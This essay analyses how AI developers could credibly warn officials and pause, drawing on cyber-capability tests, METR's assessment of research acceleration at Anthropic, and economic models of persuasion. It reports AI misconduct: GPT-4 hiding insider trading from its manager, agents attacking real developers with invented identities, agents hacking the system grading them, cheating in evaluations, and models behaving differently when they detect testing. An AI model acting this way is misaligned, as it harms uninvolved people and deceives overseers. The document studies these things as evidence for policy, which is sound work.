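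OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, a 12-for-12 result would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. The median cost per run was $168.

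Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits of the test. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards was a reasonable way to find out what a thief or a government could do with the model, but the results reveal little about what an ordinary customer could do. The missing defenders matter more, because real companies often notice intruders. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the setup error probably doesn't explain the difference between the generations, but it gives a skeptical official an easy reason to ask for another test.

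A second evaluator also found a large improvement, using different tasks that included attacks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out what it calls the Critical level of cyber capability. A model can reach that level, for example, by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily. Officials and the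 company both responded to a good demonstration by improving defenses and controlling access, and did not go beyond what it showed.

### Conduct that nobody asked for

Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception, presented an early example of propensity evidence at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader for an imaginary firm. They told the model that the firm was struggling, made its search for ordinary trades fail, and had a colleague pass it a tip about an unannounced merger. Although the model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, it made the trade in about three quarters of the runs, and usually hid the real reason when it reported to its manager.

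No one had told GPT-4 to cheat, but the researchers had designed all the pressure on it. Marius Hobbhahn, who led Apollo, told the BBC that his team had to search a little to find such a scenario. An official who heard this could not tell how often a model would behave that way in ordinary work. The declaration that governments negotiated before the summit and signed there called for cooperation on safety but did not ask anyone to slow down.

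Stronger evidence emerged by accident in July 2026. The AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skill of AI agents with internet access when some of them acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

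Willison, a software developer and blogger, found the attacks entirely unsurprising, because the institute had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the filters that developers use against cyber misuse. That is a good objection to using the test to predict how often customers will see such attacks, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute itself said the conditions did not reflect commercial use. But disabling the filters did not instruct the model to attack strangers, so the test still showed something about what the model will do without them.

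In October the AI Security Institute published a study of why Mythos 5 had carried out the attack. Researchers replayed the scenario under changed conditions to find out whether the model had misunderstood whom it was attacking. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. The replay therefore ruled out the most innocent explanation, a misunderstanding, which the original incident had left open.

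Anthropic found two recurring faults when it investigated incidents involving its own models. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The biased reasoning complicates any test of conduct, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would elsewhere. A model can also behave better because it believes it is being tested. In the October study, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved or may just have recognized the test.

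The important question for a slowdown is whether such faults get worse as models become more capable, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Newer Claude models attacked less, but the AI Security Institute found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A paused developer could help settle this by running the same set of scenarios on every model it has built, including those it never released.

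### METR's measurement of the speed-up

The most thorough outside check of a frontier developer so far assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, published it in November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the access exceeded METR's expectations, but Anthropic could decline individual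 requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 this score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later speedup.

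METR also had to work out what was causing the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

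In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa warns that feeling more productive is different from producing better models faster. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the poll figure is consistent with a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments does not change, labor must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also become harder to find,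 she arrives at about ten times. The calculation depends heavily on those assumptions, but it shows why a doubling could mean that AI already does much of the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which is the weakest part of the assessment. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR could reveal that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about that evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive.

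Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would undermine the slowdown it says it wants. But that doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a small number of officials who can protect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed another writer's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence, but a developer trying to persuade a government should provide it voluntarily.

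METR also criticized the claim in the public version of Anthropic's August risk report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that its overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

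The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the measurement, but it mattered because Anthropic's threshold for the acceleration of AI research is a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

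The assessment quickly changed some experts' minds. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone slowed development substantially. Before that, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised, because the companies had been saying much the same for months. The assessment probably persuaded people more than the companies' statements had because an outsider had looked at the data. This is good evidence that outside checking makes a warning more convincing, at least to people who already follow the subject closely.

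### Why the company should not choose the test

A company that never lies about its results can still mislead officials through its choice of test. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in their 2011 paper *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The same numbers work for a developer persuading an official.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous and will act if the chance reaches 50%. The company wants action whether or not the model is dangerous. It can choose any test, but the official knows how the test works and the company must report the result honestly. Without a test, the official does nothing. A perfect test would lead the official to act only when the model is dangerous, which is 30% of the time.

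The company can do better with a worse test. It picks one that always raises the alarm if the model is dangerous, and also raises it with probability *q* if the model is safe. After an alarm, the official's estimate of the danger is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

The company wants *q* to be as large as possible while this stays at 50% or above, which gives *q* = 3/7, or about 43%. The alarm then goes off, and the official acts, with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. In half of those cases the model is safe. No test can make the official act more often, because the official's estimates must average to the original 30%, so they can reach 50% at most 60% of the time.

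| Test | Alarm if dangerous | Alarm if safe | Belief in danger after an alarm | Chance of action | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0% | 30% |
| The company's choice | 100% | 43% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Good but imperfect | 90% | 5% | 89% | 30.5% | 6.5% |

The official makes as many mistakes with the company's test as with no test. An official who understands this has little reason to attend the demonstration. If the company can also run several tests and show only the most alarming one, even the 50% figure is too high.

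A developer who sincerely wants a slowdown should choose the more informative test, even though the tuned test brings action most often in the table. The developer does not know how sure the official must be before acting. Slowing an industry is a large and expensive measure, so the official might want to be 80% sure first. In that case, an alarm from the tuned test achieves nothing because it leaves the official only 50% sure, whereas an alarm from the good but imperfect test still leads to action.

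A company that wants to be left alone can use the same trick to reassure officials. If an official starts out 70% sure that a model is dangerous, the company can design a test that 60% of the time gives an all-clear the official will accept. Officials should therefore worry about who designed a test as much when the result is reassuring as when it is alarming.

### What a better test looks like

The main remedy is to have an outside evaluator choose the test and settle its terms before anyone sees a result. The evaluator would write down the tasks, the number of runs, the comparison models and the result that would count against the company's claim, leave a copy with a government body, and then report every run. Zero Energy already had some of these features. The institute that built it had no product to sell and expected it to hold. The institute also ran an older model alongside the new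 ones, and only that comparison shows how much the setup error mattered.

The limit on how much compute an agent may use also has to be set beforehand, since the AI Security Institute has found that raising it changes how capable the agent appears. Someone must also read the transcripts, because the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test has shown a different skill from the one the test was meant to measure, and perhaps a bad propensity.

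A second team should then be able to repeat the work, so the developer has to keep the exact version of the model and give that team the same access as the first. A pause makes this easier because the developer isn't about to replace the model.

Evidence about one company's model may not be enough to justify rules for everyone. In *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on strategy, Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman argued that a company will need to convince third parties both that its model needs stronger protections and that other models like it probably do too. Ideally, he wrote, it would have unequivocal "smoking gun" results. When a rival publishes its model, evaluators can gather some of the evidence about other models without the rival's permission. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it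 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. Officials need to hear such results even if they disappoint a developer seeking a wider slowdown by suggesting that the danger still comes mostly from the developer's own model.

The evaluator's contract matters as much as the test. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review, and they saw only the company's own report. Anthropic redacted nothing, but readers can know this only because METR disclosed it. The November assessment had better terms, which guaranteed METR the right to say when a redaction affected a finding. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed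 that person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. A government could reduce that risk by giving evaluators a legal right of access.

### Checking that the pause is real

Officials will also want to know whether the developer has really stopped. A pause is hard to see from outside because the company still uses its models, serves customers and does safety research on the same chips it would use for training.

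Compute records are the obvious place to start. An auditor can estimate how much work a company's chips could do from purchase records and electricity use, then compare this with logs of what they actually did. The accounting has to be very precise, though. Suppose a company's chips can do 1,000 units of work in six months, and its last large training run took 100. If auditors can account for 95% of the 1,000 units, the remaining 50 are enough for half of another such run. The total would also leave out chips rented in another company's data center unless the auditor checked contracts and payments.

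Training logs can show what each large job was for. They are less helpful with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, because much of that work consists of the model producing answers, as it also does for customers. Auditors would therefore need to see whether those answers were later used to change the model. The reliability of the records also depends on the systems that keep them. Bot Mutiny mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

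METR's assessment points to a deeper problem with counting chips. If faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, better methods must have caused much of it, and researchers can develop those through many small experiments. A company could stop all large training runs, keep improving its methods, and jump ahead when the pause ended. An official should ask whether the pause covers this research and, if it does not, treat the promise as a much smaller commitment.

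It would therefore help to measure results as well as inputs. METR placed Anthropic's unreleased models on a timeline by when each became available to most employees. An evaluator could keep a similar timeline during a pause by giving the best model in internal use the same set of tasks every few weeks. The scores should stay roughly flat. Better tools and prompts might raise them a little, but a sudden jump would need an explanation. These tests would miss a secret model that only a few people used, so the evaluator would also need to talk privately with staff, and staff would need a safe way to report violations.

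In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators who would check that a company was keeping its safety commitments and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what other companies did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

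Bank supervisors work for the state and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR was at Anthropic by invitation. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which is close to what an auditor of a pause would need to know. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but an official relying on the check would still have lost it. A developer that wants credit for a pause should therefore agree in writing on which records it cannot withdraw.

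### Staged demonstrations and real incidents

Some people who favor a slowdown doubt that any of this testing will matter. They expect officials to watch the demonstrations but act only after AI has done real harm. The best test of this view is an incident OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. METR independently investigated the agents' behavior and reasoning, and its findings came out about five weeks after the disclosure.

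In September Amodei said that the incident and the acceleration of AI research had changed his mind about slowing down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults and greater skill could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No published test supports this forecast, but evaluators can separately examine whether models have the skill to do this and whether they have the tendency. Zero Energy suggested in December that the skill was growing quickly.

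The incident counts against the strict version of the objection, because it moved the head of a leading company without causing serious harm. The history of biology also counts against it, because governments set rules for recombinant DNA and flu research before anyone had died of either. Staged demonstrations have had effects too, such as the British warning after Zero Energy, but those effects were defensive. Unlike Apollo's insider-trading scenario, the Hugging Face incident was not designed to alarm people, so officials did not have to wonder how many harmless scenarios the company had discarded first.

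It is still only one event, and Amodei is a chief executive who had worried about AI for years. Cotra thought METR's measurement of the speed-up was much bigger news than the attack. Officials with less expertise may well react the other way, since an attack is easier to understand than a change in the slope of a benchmark score. Amodei feared that people would dismiss the incident as one company's failure, and pointed out that similar but less severe ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

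A developer can't schedule a real incident, and letting one happen for its persuasive value would be indefensible, but it can prepare to learn from those that occur anyway. It can keep complete logs, agree in advance which outsiders will investigate, and preserve the models involved so that evaluators can replay the events with one condition changed at a time. The October study of Mythos 5 came about three months after the original incident. An evaluator who already had access and a replay ready to run could save much of that time, which matters because the developer's lead may last only months.

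## Why officials discount a company's warning, and what a pause adds

Even when an outside evaluator confirms that a model broke into a network, officials will wonder why the company wanted them to know and who would profit from the rules it is asking for. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October 2026, lawmakers and White House advisers were losing patience with AI chiefs. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, told Curi that people cannot trust billionaires to keep them safe. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, had written to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

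### Advertising and regulatory capture

A warning can also serve as an advertisement, because a model powerful enough to frighten a government must also be powerful enough to sell. Critics of Anthropic call this "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), and the timing has helped their case. Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown in June, days after it filed confidentially to go public. In November it went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Anthropic (2026) reported a final sale of 1.127 billion shares, which comes to about $93.5 billion. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model.

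The accusation of regulatory capture comes mainly from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026 and now leads the president's council on science and technology. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing.

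Sacks has since made the argument more specific. In August he argued that fear of AI leads the government to adopt strict rules that Anthropic can easily meet and that startups and open-weight developers can't, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). In October he attacked a draft bill that Anthropic wrote to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does reach smaller companies over time, because computing power gets cheaper.

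After Amodei published his legislative proposals on November 30, Sacks objected to their fixed costs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that large developers can absorb such costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the many small companies that build custom models cannot. A fixed cost does weigh more heavily on a small company. An audit costing $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, at the $65 billion annual rate reported in August, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $40 million a year.

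In a September post, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but not to ask for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, lists the requests he rejected: a waiver of antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would supersede product liability. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial that sided with him, reprinted the rest of the post, in which Sacks argued that a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to enormous lawsuits and that customers already avoid unpredictable models, so giving up some power for reliability was "simply good business". This argument matters most for a pause because, if he is right, officials can infer little about a company's motives even from a real slowdown.

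Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, wants more regulation and believes that Amodei's concern is sincere. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of that concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Officials who share this view may accept the company's warning and still ignore its advice.

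### What the companies can answer

Amodei replied to Sacks in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a set revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that chains find easier to follow. He conceded that compliance favors large companies but thought the public was better off with the rules.

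Amodei's second essay contains a stronger answer. In it, he holds that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted a protected market would usually ask for a single federal standard and a shield from liability.

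Anthropic's record on this point is uneven, though. Curi reported that the company's October bill included federal preemption, which would have overridden state AI laws, and that a senior member of its policy staff then backed away from parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes preemption unless the federal rules are rigorous. Officials who watch a company change its position within weeks have some reason to wait until they know which version will reach a vote.

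Exempting small companies also creates a problem. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those anyone can download and modify. A developer that asks for rules covering such models looks as if it wants to crush its competitors, but if it leaves them out, officials can ask why such a serious danger would come only from companies above a revenue threshold.

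Support from rivals makes a company's warning somewhat more credible. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits the day Amodei's second essay was published, and they would have little reason to back rules that mainly preserved Anthropic's lead. But their support does not resolve Sacks's worry about a cartel, since the largest companies could all gain from rules that kept everyone else out.

Companies can also point to money they have lost. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The clearest public example came in 2026, when the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon, a paying customer until then, declared it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The refusal lost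 Anthropic money and showed what it would refuse to do for the military, but it didn't show that Anthropic would give up first place. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is left no choice by circumstances.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

A company can profit from a rule and still be right that the rule is necessary. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years, although it promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. In September 1986 it endorsed limits on worldwide emissions. A year later, governments agreed on the Montreal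 Protocol, which eventually ended most CFC production.

DuPont had good commercial reasons to change sides. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American producers feared more domestic rules that their foreign competitors would escape. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless a rule forced the change. DuPont had the research staff to develop substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that the company came to see regulation as a business opportunity.

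DuPont was largely serving its own interests when it changed its position on CFCs, but the gases were destroying the ozone layer all the same. Officials did not need to trust the company, because they had measurements from scientists who had nothing to sell, including the British team that reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. DuPont's change of position removed a powerful opponent but added little to the evidence. The company was also an unreliable guide to the science. In early March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

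### How much words can carry

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey. In their standard example, applied to AI, a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and an official considers every value equally likely. The official wants rules as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants them stricter by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, and the official knows *b*.

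An exact report cannot work. If the official believed it, the company would add *b* to the true figure. The official would learn to subtract *b*, and the company would then exaggerate further. Only rough categories survive, and the number of categories is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The value must be below 1. With a bias of 0.05, three categories give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the company can send at most three distinguishable messages. With a bias of 0.25, two categories already give exactly 1, so the company's messages convey nothing.

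With a bias of 0.05, the three categories run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The company can therefore be fairly precise when it reassures the official, but its most alarming message covers more than half the scale. An official who hears that message cannot tell a worrying model from a catastrophic one and responds to the average, about 0.73, so a company whose model is at 0.95 has no way to convey that the danger is higher.

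Unlike the official in the example, real officials don't know how large the company's bias is, or even its direction. An AI company may want stricter rules for its rivals and looser ones for itself. Lawmakers complained to Curi that executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

Advice carries more weight when it goes against what the adviser would normally recommend. Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a decision-maker can sensibly prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one for this reason. The decision-maker learns little from a recommendation of the adviser's usual favorite, but a recommendation against it must rest on strong evidence. Suppose an investor known for opposing AI rules would endorse a particular warning 30% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it were not. That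 endorsement would raise an official's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 20% to 88%.

An AI company that asks for limits on AI seems to fit Calvert's description, and VandeHei and Allen give roughly this reason for believing the companies. Sacks and Karpf deny that it fits, because they think the companies would gain from the limits. Warnings about a model's misconduct are harder to dismiss than warnings about its skill. Few customers want a model that attacks strangers unprompted, so a company that reports such behavior in its own product probably loses sales.

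### The same official, with and without a pause

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what a pause could add. An official thinks there is a 20% chance that a frontier model poses a serious danger and a 50% chance that the company is sincere. A sincere company has a 90% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. A self-interested company has an 80% chance of issuing a warning either way.

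If the danger is real, the official should expect a warning with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. If it is not, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. After a warning, the official's belief in the danger becomes

(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.45) ≈ 32%.

The warning also lowers the official's belief that the company is sincere, from 50% to about 25%, because self-interested companies warn much more often than sincere ones.

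Now suppose that a sincere company both warns and pauses with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.03 if it is not, while a self-interested one does so with probability 0.05 either way. Across both types of company, the probability of a warning and a pause is 0.325 if the danger is real and 0.04 if it is not. Seeing both raises belief in the danger to about 67% and belief in the company's sincerity to about 74%.

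Once officials know that a company could pause, a warning without a pause persuades them less. In this example, such a warning raises their belief in the danger only to 24%. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Because Anthropic continues to train models, officials can reasonably infer that it does not believe this. Sacks's challenge to stop asking and slow down relies on much the same inference.

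Karpf remarked that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, since readers who already think he is responsible see it as responsible, while those who think he is a huckster see it as a sales pitch.

| Official's initial belief that the company is sincere | Belief in danger after a warning | After a warning and a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 35% |
| 50% | 32% | 67% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |

A warning from a company that officials already trust persuades them more than a pause by one they think is a fraud. That trust depends on how a company ordinarily behaves, and Anthropic damaged it in the autumn of 2026. Curi reports that Amodei attended a White House gathering in late September without mentioning incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on October 8 and published an account the next evening. One official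 told Curi that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

A pause also shows only what the company believes. Many people join safety-minded developers because they already fear AI, so these companies may pause too readily. If a sincere company would pause 30% of the time when there was no serious danger, instead of 3%, the pause would raise the official's belief in serious danger to only 32%, the same as the plain warning did. A good independent test does not depend on the company's judgment. If a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, a positive result would by itself raise the official's belief from 20% to 82%.

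### The price of a convincing pause

The jump to 67% depends on self-interested companies hardly ever pausing, and they will hold back only if pausing costs them more than they expect to gain. Let *C* be the cost of the pause to the company. Let *G* be the private gain it expects from the regulation that the pause might bring, allowing for the chance that no regulation follows. A sincere company also cares about the harm that regulation would prevent, and *V* is the value it places on that, discounted in the same way. A self-interested company pauses if *C* is less than *G*, and a sincere one if *C* is less than *G* + *V*. A pause therefore separates the two when

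*G* < *C* < *G* + *V*.

Suppose a pause would raise the chance of new rules by 10 percentage points, and the rules would bring the company $50 billion in extra profit. *G* is then $5 billion. If a sincere company values preventing the harm at $500 billion, *V* is $50 billion. A pause costing $20 billion would distinguish the sincere company from a self-interested one, because only the sincere company would be willing to pay for it. Both would be willing to pay for a $2 billion pause, so officials couldn't use it to tell them apart.

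If officials were so unresponsive that a pause raised the chance of rules by only 2 percentage points, *G* + *V* would fall to $11 billion, and even the sincere company would not spend $20 billion on a pause. Officials who say that no pause will change their minds may therefore never see a sincere one, except from a company that would pause anyway to gain time for safety research.

A developer can also make a given pause more convincing by reducing *G*. It could back rules that restrict the leading developer most, accept full liability and give up any exemption that would favor it. Amodei's reply to Sacks, that the proposals hurt Anthropic more than its smaller competitors, is most useful here because officials can ask those competitors instead of taking his word for it.

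### What different pauses cost

A leader's pause is least convincing at the start. A company that is six months ahead can pause for three months and still have the best model, so it gives up little while officials are deciding whether to believe it. It gives up more as rivals catch up, but by then its evidence is no longer unique and governments have less reason to listen to it. A leader is also likely to have the largest *G*, since rules that slowed everyone equally would preserve its position. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Companies therefore have a good reason to want coordination whether or not they are sincere about safety, so officials can't treat a request for it as evidence of sincerity.

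How much a lagging company gives up by pausing depends on what it could have done instead. A company with the money and chips for another serious attempt at the lead could lose its future as a frontier developer, while one whose investors had already lost interest gives up almost nothing and gets a more dignified exit. An official could learn a lot about which case applies from the company's recent fundraising and its contracts for computing power.

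Almost any company can make a short pause at little cost. Anthropic's postponement was for at least six weeks, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. The transfers were a real sacrifice, since few people can do that work. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have welcomed a lower risk of accidents. Still, if the owners ended up no poorer, Sacks's view that slowing down is good business looks correct for a delay of this size. If a self-interested company would make such a cheap pause 30% of the time, the official's belief in the worked example would rise to about 41%, instead of 67%.

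The reason for a pause also matters. Kahn reported that OpenAI halted parts of its training for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Almost any company would stop to fix its security after such an incident, so the halt was evidence that the problem was serious but only weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. Anthropic's delay followed no particular incident, which makes it somewhat better evidence of what the company believes.

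A pause sets a company back less if its research continues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the rest of Anthropic's research and development can continue during the delay, so the company may lose much less than six weeks of progress. Stopping capability research too would set the company back far more and send a much stronger signal, provided that outsiders could check it.

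### How officials respond to evidence

All of this assumes that officials weigh evidence roughly in line with the calculation. Economists have tested that assumption in the field, mostly with evidence about ordinary public programs.

*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials wanted to learn the results of studies, changed their beliefs after learning them, and placed more value on studies with larger samples. In the other, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. These mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters than those of mayors who had not heard the evidence.

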